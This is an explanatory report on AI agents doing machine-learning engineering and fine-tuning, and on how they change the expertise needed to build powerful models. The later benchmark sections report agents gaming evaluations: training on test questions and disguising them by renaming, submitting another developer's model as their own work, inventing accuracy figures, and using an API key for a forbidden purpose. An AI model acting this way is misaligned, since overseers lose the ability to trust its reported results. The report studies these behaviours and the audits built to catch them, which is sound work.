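# AI agents that do machine-learning engineering, and what they do to the need for scarce experts

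## What a model-training team does

A large language model is a program that produces text or computer code by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. To build a strong one, a developer needs many specialised chips (the computing power they supply is called compute), a lot of text, and people who can use both to produce a working model. Those people have been scarce, but AI systems now do a growing share of their work, from writing the training code to finding out why a training run failed. This raises the question of who can build powerful AI if AI can do the engineering.

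The systems that do this work are agents, AI models that work towards a goal over many steps by writing and running code, reading the results and deciding what to do next. An agent in charge of a training run overnight might read the log every few minutes, notice that the error has jumped, stop the run, go back to the last saved copy of the model and start again with a gentler setting. A model can do this only with a harness (some writers say scaffold), the software around it that provides tools, memory and a procedure. Any result for an agent therefore applies to a specific combination of model and harness.

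The talent barrier is the amount of scarce human expertise that a developer needs to build a model of a given capability when compute and data are available. It matters for safety because it helps determine how many developers can build a dangerous model. Each additional one is another chance for a serious mistake, and another party who might misuse the model or let someone steal it. Suppose, for illustration, that every such developer runs a 2% risk of disaster each year, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 10% with five developers and about 64% with fifty. Real developers are not independent, since they copy each other's methods and safeguards, and a newcomer may be more careful than the leaders or much less careful. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, is mostly concerned with the leading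 companies, where automated research could leave people with less understanding of what is going on and less time to react. But it also mentions malicious actors who might deliberately train harmful goals into a model, a risk that grows with the number of people able to train one.

### From raw text to a finished model

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company, which hosts and builds open AI models, trained SmolLM3. The model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the team trained it on 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, using 384 chips for nearly a month. That is small by the standards of frontier labs, the few companies with the most capable models at a given time, but the stages are much the same and many of the same things can go wrong.

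A model-training team starts by preparing data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team at Marin, an open project to train language models, began with 152 public datasets holding about 25 trillion tokens. Its software removed 2.33 billion duplicate documents and sorted the rest by topic and quality into 200 groups. The team then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to estimate how often the model should see each group. This work takes statistical skill and a feel for what a given kind of text will teach, but intuition is a poor guide. Hugging Face found that a mixture with 25% computer code, a share that earlier research had recommended, made its model noticeably worse on English tests, and cut the share to 10%. Trusting a dataset's labels is a worse mistake, because a portion marked for training may contain questions from a well-known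 test, as Held warns. A team that misses this can pay for a whole training run and get test scores that partly reflect memorization. Marin's filter looks for runs of 13 words that match a test and deletes every document it flags, which removed 13.66 billion tokens in all.

Next the team chooses the architecture, the internal layout of the model. The main skill here is restraint, and successful teams nearly always start from a layout that someone else has shown to work. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot based Kimi K2 on the design of V3, a model from its competitor DeepSeek. Hugging Face made no change unless a test showed that it helped. The components interact, so a team that makes five plausible improvements at once and gets a worse model can't tell which one caused the problem.

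Those tests are small trial runs, which practitioners call ablations, and teams also use them to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Hugging Face trained the same 1-billion-parameter model four times, changing only the learning rate. At 0.0001, training was stable but slow. Rates of 0.0005 and 0.005 worked about equally well. At 0.05, ten times higher, the loss (the model's prediction error) shot up early and never came down, so the model was useless.

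Designing such trials takes experimental skill, and the usual mistake is to assume that a result from a small model will hold at full size. In Hugging Face's trials on a 1-billion-parameter model, Muon, a newer method for updating the parameters, beat the standard method after the team tuned Muon. At 3 billion parameters, training with Muon broke down more often, perhaps because of an unrelated bug, and the team went back to the standard method.

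The team also needs systems engineers to keep the cluster's hundreds or thousands of chips working as one machine. Within hours of the start of SmolLM3's training run, training speed collapsed. The 24 terabytes of text sat on shared network storage, which had filled up and begun to evict files that the chips still needed. The engineers copied everything to the disks inside each machine and kept a spare machine loaded and ready, but the speed still dropped. They could reproduce the fault on any single machine they picked, which ruled out broken hardware, and they traced it to the program that feeds text to the chips. That program built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so the short trials had never exposed the problem.

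Once the cluster works, the team can start pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or code. Pretraining requires close monitoring and skill at diagnosing problems. SmolLM3 trained smoothly for two days, with the loss falling as expected. At around 1 trillion tokens, however, the team found that it was doing worse than saved copies of one of their older models, which was little more than half its size. They had tested nearly every difference between the two projects. One exception was that the new model did not fit on one chip, so the software split its layers across two. They trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The code had given both chips the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random starting values, so the two parts of the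 model had starting values that were related when they should have been independent.

The repair took a couple of lines of code. The team threw away the trillion tokens of training and started again, losing roughly 18,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). They expected that carrying on would have produced a model about as good as the old one with almost twice the compute.

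Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use, using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for solving problems. The skill lies in specifying behaviour through data, where mistakes can be hard to see. Hugging Face's processing code once deleted every system message (the standing instructions that tell an assistant how to behave in a conversation) from the training examples. The error did not show up in the test scores, but someone noticed it while chatting with the model.

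Teams evaluate the model throughout this work. The SmolLM3 team caught its worst bug only because it was testing early and had an older model to compare with. Choosing tests that track the abilities a team wants is itself a skill. Later, under deadline pressure, the SmolLM3 team began post-training before many of its tests were ready, and its test for long documents wasn't ready until a few days before release. Without those tests, a training run can improve one ability while damaging another that nobody is measuring.

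### Why so few people can do it

Much of this knowledge is not written down. Tunstall, a member of the SmolLM3 team, writes in the abstract of the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the important decisions never make it into the final paper. Published reports describe the recipe that worked and leave out the attempts that failed. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese market for AI researchers, compares the situation with the early semiconductor industry, where patents never fully captured the craft of making chips, and that craft spread between firms as people changed jobs.

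The other reason is practice. Hugging Face calls model training a learning-by-doing discipline, in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that does so every year. But practice at large scale requires a large cluster, and according to 智能涌现, the compute for one full experiment on a big model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million. Few companies can pay for that, and few of their employees get to direct a run. A headhunter told the outlet that about 200 people in all of China can lead large-scale pretraining. That is a recruiter's guess, and recruiters benefit from scarcity, but a personnel manager at ByteDance also recalled a 2024 target list of only a few hundred names.

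Pay supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 staff on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. The average cost per employee is not quite a researcher's wage, because only 34 of the 110 worked in research and development, according to company accounts cited by McMurray in *OpenAI outpaid quant trading firms in London last year*.

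Estimates of team size vary widely. The industry's rule of thumb for a model of 500 billion parameters is at least several dozen people, and hundreds at the big companies, according to the Chinese technology column 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026). Hugging Face says two or three people are enough to pretrain something like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Part of the gap arises because Hugging Face counts only the core pretraining team, assumes its members are experienced and have enough compute, and adds a few more people for each further job, such as post-training. Its estimate is also for a model that others had already shown how to build. On that reading, head count is a bad measure of the talent barrier, because three people are enough if they have the right expertise.

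### Execution and research judgement

The work above requires both execution and research judgement. Execution is the coding, running, monitoring, debugging and tuning needed to carry out a chosen piece of research. Research judgement is choosing which ideas to try, which results to trust and when to commit large amounts of compute. Toner and colleagues distinguish the typical tasks of research engineers from those of research scientists at the leading companies in nearly the same way. They also divide AI research into four levels, ordered roughly from those that look easiest to automate to those that look hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. The first two levels correspond to execution.

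A single episode can require both execution and judgement. When SmolLM3 fell behind its predecessor, training the comparison models and correcting the seeds was execution. It took judgement to distrust a run whose loss curve looked healthy and to discard a trillion tokens of work. Good execution also cannot make up for a bad choice of question. Hugging Face warns that a flawless experiment on something irrelevant wastes as much compute as a sloppy one on something important.

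How far agents lower the talent barrier depends on whether they can do only the execution or also exercise research judgement. If execution took up 80% of a team's hours and agents took over all of it, a group one fifth the size could build the same model, but it would consist of the people who are hardest to hire. The start-up Mirendil reported an arrangement of this kind in October 2026, with one researcher deciding what to try and what to trust while agents did nearly everything else. If agents also acquire good research judgement, even that small group becomes unnecessary, and the remaining barrier is the cost of compute and data.

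### Three meanings of "match"

People who ask whether a small team could match a frontier lab may have any of three goals in mind, and the answer can depend on which one.

One goal is to match the frontier, that is, to have a model as good as the best in the world at the time. The frontier keeps advancing, and the leaders have agents too, often better ones than they have released. Cheaper engineering therefore speeds up both the leaders and the teams trying to catch them, and differences in compute may keep them apart however cheap labour becomes.

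A more modest goal is to match the best models of some months ago. A team doing this knows the goal is achievable, and often roughly how to reach it, from published papers and from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its progress can then be judged by how far it lags behind the leading teams. That lag can shrink, or stay constant for years while both the team and the leaders improve.

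The remaining goal is to reach a fixed level of capability that is dangerous whatever the leaders are doing, such as enough skill to help a novice make a biological weapon. If the leaders reach that level in 2027 and a small team always trails them by eighteen months, the team never catches up by either of the other standards, but it still has the dangerous model by 2029. The lag also matters, partly because the leaders may have better defences to offer everyone else by then.

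Reaching a fixed level of capability does get cheaper over time. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes how Hugo Vergnes, working alone in the evenings, trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model in 43 hours on eight rented chips. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, which combines results from a set of language tests, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But GPT-2 is not considered dangerous now, and $998 is far too little to train a model near the 2026 frontier. The price of reaching a dangerous level may also fall more slowly than the price of reaching an old, modest one.

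## Competitions and code repositories: building ordinary models

The simplest way to test an agent's engineering is to have it build an ordinary machine-learning model, such as one that spots diseased leaves in photographs or predicts taxi fares. One chip can often train such a model in hours. The developer still has to prepare data, choose an architecture, tune settings and find bugs, but does not have to keep hundreds of chips working together, which gave the SmolLM3 team much trouble.

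Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has many problems with human results for comparison. Organisers publish a dataset and a measure of success, and entrants try to predict answers the organisers have kept back. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past competitions into a test for agents. The agent gets the description and the data, works alone for up to 24 hours with one chip, and submits a file of predictions. Grading software then compares the entry with the human leaderboard and awards a medal if it would have ranked high enough. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more teams, and in the top 40% when there are fewer than 250. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

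In October 2024, the best combination Chan and colleagues tried was OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of attempts. Agents at the time often made basic mistakes, such as running commands that overloaded the machine's memory and ended the run. When the team gave GPT-4o a second chip, they found no attempt to use it in the logs they read.

Scores have since more than quadrupled. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 70.7% of the competitions within 24 hours and 76.0% within 48, from one run at each length. Its table also lists AIBuildAI-2, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, at 70.7%, and ScienceFlow, which uses a DeepSeek model, at 70.2%. One competition is worth 1.3 percentage points, so the three systems are effectively tied at 24 hours. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports at least one medal in 54 of the 75 competitions over three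 runs, and in 35 of those 54 the first medal came within four hours.

Disarray, a system combining models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored 77.8% in February 2026. But its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test answers, and Chen and colleagues exclude such entries from their comparison.

### How the agents search

The harness can matter more than the model. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a harness built for this kind of problem, and in 0.8% with MLAB, a general-purpose harness. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview in AIDE only doubled the score.

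*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats engineering as a search through possible programs. In the competition on diseased leaves, for example, the harness first prompts the model for several complete programs, each with a short plan, such as using a particular type of neural network. It runs each program, which trains on most of the labelled photographs and measures its accuracy on the rest, the validation data. If a program crashes, the harness gives the model the error log and prompts it for a repair, up to a fixed number of tries.

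Once it has enough working drafts, the harness picks the one with the best validation score and prompts the language model to make exactly one change, such as a different way of updating the parameters. That way any change in the score has one likely cause, which is also why Hugging Face tested its changes separately. The harness stores every version in a tree, linked to the version it came from, and gives the model a short summary of past attempts. It repeats the cycle from the best version so far until time runs out, then submits the version with the highest validation score. The language model only writes the programs, while a simple fixed rule decides whether to draft, repair or improve.

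Later systems have kept much of this outline. For example, *MLEvolve* (2026) starts with three drafts, works on three branches in parallel and allows up to 500 steps in 12 hours.

AIDE searches greedily. It nearly always works on the version that looks best so far, so it can spend a whole day polishing a mediocre idea. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with two more elaborate strategies. Monte Carlo tree search spends some of its effort on less promising branches in case they lead somewhere better, and evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, which it alters and combines. The team also varied the operators, which are the harness's standard requests to the model (draft, repair, improve). Their best pairing of strategy and operators raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest competitions,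 from 39.6% to 47.7%.

*AIRA2*, the follow-up by Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), reports that elaborate search strategies did not do significantly better than the greedy one when the operators were held fixed. The agents lost more at the end of the run, when they often submitted a program that was not the best they had. If they had chosen their final entry by its true test score, which they could not see, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher.

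Suppose an agent writes 100 equally good programs, and the random way each one divides its data shifts its measured score with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest score will then be about 2.5 points too high, though its program is no better than the others. A program that really is a point better can easily score lower. Longer searches test more programs, which tends to inflate the highest score further. Earlier researchers had seen agents' results get worse as the search went on, and took this for overfitting, in which a program fits the quirks of its validation data and does worse on new data.

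Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed the scoring to test whether noise had caused the earlier decline. They used the same data split for every program, hid the answers from the agent, scored each program in a separate environment, and set aside another portion of the data for choosing the final program. With eight chips on a set of 30 competitions, their agent's average rank rose from above 81.5% of the human field after 24 hours to above 83.1% after 72. They concluded that noisy scoring had caused most of the earlier decline. Deciding which results to trust is part of research judgement, and here people did much of that work in advance by building a better scoring procedure into the harness.

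Chen and colleagues' agent does more analysis before it searches. It examines the data and the machine, lists what is likely to limit performance, looks up possible remedies, and gives each one a confidence score. It then tests the remedies one at a time, updating its confidence after each result. In a controlled comparison on MLE-bench Lite, its first complete program won a medal 57.6% of the time. The same models won 28.8% of the time when they looked up methods without first diagnosing the problem, and 12.1% when they started coding straight away. This is a modest form of research judgement, on problems where each test takes hours at most.

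### What a medal leaves out

Medals are a coarse measure. In a competition to find cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score, so an entry scoring 0.99996 out of 1 ranks at the 87.7th percentile and wins no medal (*MLE-World*, 2026). Medal counts can also favor a method that ranks lower on average. In the same paper, AIDE won gold in 11.8% of runs and a rival method called Fusion in 5.9%, although Fusion produced valid entries more often and ranked about 10 percentile points higher on average.

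A more serious limitation is that Kaggle's organisers have already done some of the hardest work by posing a clear question, cleaning and documenting the data, and choosing the measure of success. Chan and colleagues point out that real AI research may start without a clear problem statement, and that working out the data and the measure is part of the job. SmolLM3's developers, for example, could not have used a leaderboard to check whether they had chosen the right tests.

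The competitions are also old, so an agent in 2026 can use methods that the human entrants did not have, and a medal does not mean that it would beat today's competitors. Many winners have also published their solutions, which may be in a model's training data. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o. It did no better on competitions whose web pages seemed familiar to it, and its medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%, when all 75 descriptions were rewritten to disguise their origin. That is good evidence about GPT-4o, but later models were trained on different data, and Chen and colleagues' agent also searches the web during the run.

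Some of the files contain the answers. In one of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite, the task is to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded. One column names the giver if there was one, so a program that uses that column can score perfectly.

Despite these caveats, the rise from 17% to over 70% reflects real improvement. The competitions were already old in 2024, when agents usually failed to win medals in them. But the score covers only self-contained problems that start from an empty file, while engineers spend much of their time changing code that other people wrote.

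### Changing code that already exists

In *MLOps-Bench*, Tran, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Oracle tested agents on the upkeep of machine-learning systems. A task might be to make a program reject malformed data, save a record of how it trained a model, or raise an alarm when predictions start to drift. The team used AI to write 212 tasks for 31 public code repositories (collections of a project's files). They set aside 25 for developing the benchmark and scored agents on the other 187. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 31.2% of the tasks and passed 68.7% of the individual tests.

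Both figures can be true because a task counts as complete only if all its tests pass, and each task has about seven. If each test had an independent 68.7% chance of passing, an agent would complete only about 7% of the tasks. Codex did much better because its failures clustered. It got some tasks entirely right and went wrong in several places on others.

Tran and colleagues take the gap between the two figures as evidence of substantial partial progress. That reading is a little generous, because 736 of the evaluation's 1,299 tests only check that existing features still work. An agent that changed nothing should pass nearly all of those and score about 57%. The other five agents in the study scored between 31% and 53%, which suggests that they broke features that had worked before. Their most common errors included broken or missing imports, the lines that connect one file to another.

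For five of the six agents, including Codex, the most common fault was code that did the wrong thing. It accounted for 57% of Codex's failures. Such faults are easy to miss, as when Hugging Face's code deleted the system messages. The test may understate what agents can do now, since OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-5.5. It may also overstate their ability, because its requests are more explicit than most requests engineers receive.

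Research code is harder in one respect, because nobody has written down the correct change. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents 48 published papers with their code and data, and asked them to beat the papers' results. The researchers compared two harnesses. One lets the model work step by step with ordinary tools. The other, which the researchers designed, explores a tree of solutions, abandons weak branches and reflects on failures.

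The search harness helped GPT-5 much more than Claude Sonnet 4. In six-hour runs, GPT-5 beat the published result 9.4% of the time with the step-by-step harness and 33.9% with the search harness. In twelve-hour runs with the search harness, it did so 49.0% of the time. Switching Claude Sonnet 4 from the step-by-step harness to the search harness raised its rate from 24.5% to 30.2% in six-hour runs but lowered it from 22.9% to 19.8% in twelve-hour runs.

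The successes are also less impressive than they sound, because any improvement over the published figure counts, even one small enough to come from a lucky random seed. In six of the eight combinations of model, harness and run length, the median task showed no improvement.

Some runs also ended in reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task it was meant to measure. An agent might write a program that returns an invented accuracy figure without training a model. The team's auditing software checked for figures typed directly into the code, missing model files, and training logs that did not fit the claimed result. With the step-by-step harness, it flagged 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs, compared with about 10% of GPT-5's. With the search harness, it flagged no runs by either model.

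Moukpe and colleagues did not test which part of the harness caused that contrast, or measure how often the audit misses a cheat. Both models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a small team that hands its experiments to agents still has to find out which of the reported gains are real, and that takes either an expert or a very good audit.

SmolLM3's developers needed their experience most for debugging. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant bugs in working machine-learning repositories, anywhere from data loading to the final evaluation. Other agents had to repair the code without seeing the original or a list of the bugs. With one bug per repository, the best of 14 models solved 95% of the tasks. In the hardest group, with about fifty bugs per repository, the best solved 9%.

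Much of that fall is simple arithmetic, and the individual bugs need not have been any harder to find. An agent that fixed each bug 95% of the time, independently of the others, would fix all fifty in only about 8% of repositories.

Wu and colleagues also studied what makes coding tasks hard in general. They related average scores on eight public benchmarks to three groups of features: the size of the repository, the connections between its files, and the extent of the repair, meaning the number of files, separate places and lines it has to change. The extent of the repair mattered most, with about three times the weight of the connections between files. A large repository is manageable if the fault is in one place. The resulting index accounts for 95% of the variation in average scores, though a close fit is easier to get with only eight benchmarks. Still, when the team predicted each benchmark's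 average score from the other seven, the average error was only about 5 percentage points.

The index would rate SmolLM3's worst bug as easy because the fix was short, but the bug took a trillion tokens of training to show. Counting changed lines doesn't measure how much training it takes for a symptom to appear, which can be the main difficulty in a large run.

### A small model trained for the work

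The best scores above mostly depend on models that their developers rent out over the internet, or on elaborate harnesses. A gain from one harness may also disappear in another. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the same base model could perform very differently in different harnesses. Several groups have therefore tried to train the skill into the model itself. Wu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on their planted bugs until it rivalled frontier models at repairing them.

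*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Kaggle competitions. The team started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to run it. Software turned past competitions into practice tasks, and the team excluded any that overlapped with the test. The team first trained the model to imitate recorded runs by "teacher" models. If a teacher found a strong solution and then made it worse, the team cut the later part of the run.

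The model then practised by itself and received a reward after each experiment rather than at the end of the run. A crash it caused earned −1. A valid entry below the medal threshold earned about −0.4, a bronze or silver medal about 1, and a gold about 2. Valid entries also received a small bonus if they did better than the previous valid entry, or a small penalty if they did worse.

Training raised its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 37.9% to 72.7%, in runs of up to 12 hours on one chip. Du and colleagues also ran most of the models in a commercial coding harness, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

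| Model | Medal rate in MLExpert's harness | Medal rate in Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before the training | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 77.3% | 72.7% |

Each of the 22 competitions is worth about 4.5 points, so MLExpert trails GPT-5.6 Sol by the equivalent of one competition. Training raised MLExpert's score by 35 points in its own harness and by 27 in Claude Code, so the gain did not come only from learning to use one harness.

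The result is narrower than the table suggests. Chan and colleagues put a competition in this group if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Most of the models score above 70%, and at least one competition gives away its answer, so the test can hardly separate strong models any more. MLExpert was also trained on Kaggle competitions to win Kaggle medals, and its early training drew on other models' work, while the larger models are generalists.

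Using AI for routine engineering, though, no longer requires a frontier lab's service. At two bytes per parameter, a model of this size takes up about 70 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H200, the type of chip that Du and colleagues used for the competitions. A company that rents out its model can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, but it has no such control over someone who runs a model like this on their own machine.

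## Fine-tuning small language models on a budget

MLExpert took an existing language model and trained it further for one kind of work. Agents can now attempt this kind of training themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test as far as they could.

The four base models are Google's Gemma 3, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The seven tests cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), short Python programs (HumanEval), function calling (BFCL), creative writing (ArenaHard-Writing) and health advice (HealthBench-Easy). Function calling means turning a plain-language request into an exact command for another piece of software. Pairing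 every model with every test gives 28 tasks.

The agent has unrestricted internet access and can run the test script as often as it likes. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings, and nobody answers its questions. It may not train on the test's questions or answers or alter the scoring script, and it may submit only a model that it trained from the provided base model. After each run, a second agent checks the code for violations. If it finds one, the run receives the score of the untrained model.

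### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma 3 to write Python. The agent first listed seven tasks, checked the timer and confirmed which chip it had. It then tried the base model on 20 of the test's problems, and the model solved none.

Next it searched the web for a public collection of programming exercises with solutions, and wrote a training script. The script used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. To keep test questions out of the training data, the script also discarded any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval. This was a sensible precaution, but the list didn't cover all 164 problems in the test.

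The agent then started a training run that was too long for its time limit, with two passes through 203,178 examples. The run hit the limit and stopped after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. An experienced engineer would have timed the first few hundred steps and seen that the whole job would take nearly 15 hours.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass, and doubled the number of examples that the chip handled at once. This time training finished, but the test script crashed. The agent worked out that the software needed a settings file for images because Gemma 3 can also process them. It downloaded the file, and the model now solved 28.7% of 150 problems. The agent trained once more, on up to 30,000 examples with two passes, reached 37.3%, and copied the result into the submission folder.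 The run had taken 104 steps and 9 hours 20 minutes, and had cost $4.62 in fees for Opus 4.5. Renting the chip for that long would cost less than $30.

The coding and debugging were competent, but more than half of the available time went on a job that could never have finished. This was a planning failure that better coding would not have prevented.

### How close the agents came

The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. The average gives more weight to tests on which the developers' post-training made less difference.

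| Test | Base model | Base model with worked examples in the prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Developers' own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| School arithmetic | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
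| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Python programs | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The scores in the first column are misleadingly low because base models often give their answers in a form that the scoring software does not accept. On the multiple-choice science test, they averaged 8.5%, although random guessing would earn 25%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt fixes much of the formatting problem and raises the average to 18.1% without any training.

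Against that more demanding baseline, Opus 4.6 leads by about five points, and function calling accounts for the entire lead. On the other six tests combined, its trained models did slightly worse than the untrained ones given examples. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, a short guide by a research group that tracks AI progress, is therefore too generous to the paper's best agent when it says the average reflects broad skill at post-training and does not depend on any single task. The first column is still relevant, because teaching a model to answer properly without examples is a real part of post-training.

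The agents' habits help explain the low scores. Nearly all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort revising the data and settings. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of tasks and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 in 33%. Many agents also stopped early. GPT-5.3 Codex used an average of 1 hour and 39 minutes even on its more thorough setting. When Rank and colleagues extended the limit to 20 hours, agents often quit before the tenth hour, so the team abandoned the experiment. An agent that settles for the first method it thinks of and leaves most of its compute unused lacks research judgement more than coding ability.

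Scores have still risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, averaged 17.1%. In June 2026, *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presented a purpose-built harness in which GPT-5.4 scored 26.9%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so these figures probably understate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

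### Beating the developers on one test

In three cases, an agent's version of a model scored higher than the developer's own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3 to score 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, even though Hugging Face had trained its version to use tools. An agent-trained Gemma 3 also scored 33% on graduate-level science, compared with 31% for Google's version, but the test has only 448 questions, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

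The 89% is also somewhat suspect, because GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on this test's questions in other runs, using three of the four base models. The result stands only because the second agent found no violation in the run that produced it.

Even if all three results are sound, the agents had an easier job than Google and Hugging Face, which needed a single model that could hold a conversation, reason, write code, work in several languages and refuse dangerous requests. Much of the work is balancing those abilities. An agent with one target can ignore the others, so a model it has tuned for ten hours on function calling may have become worse at conversation, and the function-calling score would not show that.

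Function calling suits this approach well because the answer is a short command in a fixed format, software can check it exactly, and the internet has plenty of examples to imitate. On creative writing, which is closer to what people want from an assistant, the developers' versions averaged 70.2%, and no agent got above about 10%.

A model that improves at only one task can still be useful or dangerous. A company that wants a small model to operate its booking software does not need it to converse well. Neither does someone who wants a model for one harmful purpose, and that person would benefit if fine-tuning also removed the model's refusals. But the method requires a test that measures the ability in question, which someone has to write.

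### Cheating that a beginner would miss

Agents also raised their scores by breaking the rules. In the runs that Rank and colleagues audited most closely, the second agent flagged 23 cases of forbidden training data across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Eight of those were in its 12 runs on the Python test.

Some of the cheating would have been obvious to anyone who opened the files. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test, repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3 and noted in the script that its own models had produced garbage.

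Others would be much harder for a beginner to spot. Opus 4.6 copied Python problems from the test into its training data and added a suffix to each function's name, which would hide them from a simple search for the originals. It also studied which function-calling questions the model got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those. In another run, it used a public dataset that contains problems derived from the Python test. That could have been an honest mistake. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's problem with the function-calling test could have been one too, because the public copy of that test stores its questions in a folder labelled as training data. Held warns of this kind of mistake, and someone who has never prepared a dataset would probably make it.

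In one violation, an agent misused a key to OpenAI's service. It had the key because some of the tests use an OpenAI model as the judge, and it had been told to use the key only for scoring. About two and a half hours into a run, the agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted that it was not allowed to use the service to write training data. At around hour seven, after several failed attempts at training, it used the service for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see. If so, a team can't count on an agent following a rule throughout a long job if the rule is stated only at the start. Limiting what the key can do would be safer.

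Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may cheat more because they are better at finding ways to do it. Their results give this limited support. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the second-best average, had no violations, and GPT-5.3 Codex had one serious case.

The practical danger for a team with no expert is that it can judge the model only by its score. Suppose the company with the booking software gets back a model that scores 91% on its 200 sample requests. If the agent trained on those requests, the model may fail on new ones, and the company will find out from its customers. If the agent substituted somebody else's model, the company has paid for training that never happened. Small teams can copy part of the remedy, because the auditor in PostTrainBench is itself an AI agent with a page of written instructions. But it can miss cheats and flag legitimate runs as cheating, and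 people had to know what to forbid before they could write the instructions. Keeping a second set of requests that the agent never sees takes less skill and catches more.

### Expertise stored in a harness

Yu and colleagues asked whether agents would do better if the harness supplied some of what experienced engineers know. AutoTrainess adds written procedures and ready-made scripts to an ordinary coding harness, and the agent must work through them in a cycle.

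At the start of each cycle, the agent identifies the main problem in the previous results, chooses one change and states what would count as success. Before preparing data, it reads the test's scoring script to see what form the answers must take. A checking step then looks for corrupted, duplicated or leaked examples. This step can approve the data, send the agent back to repair them, or have it choose a different source.

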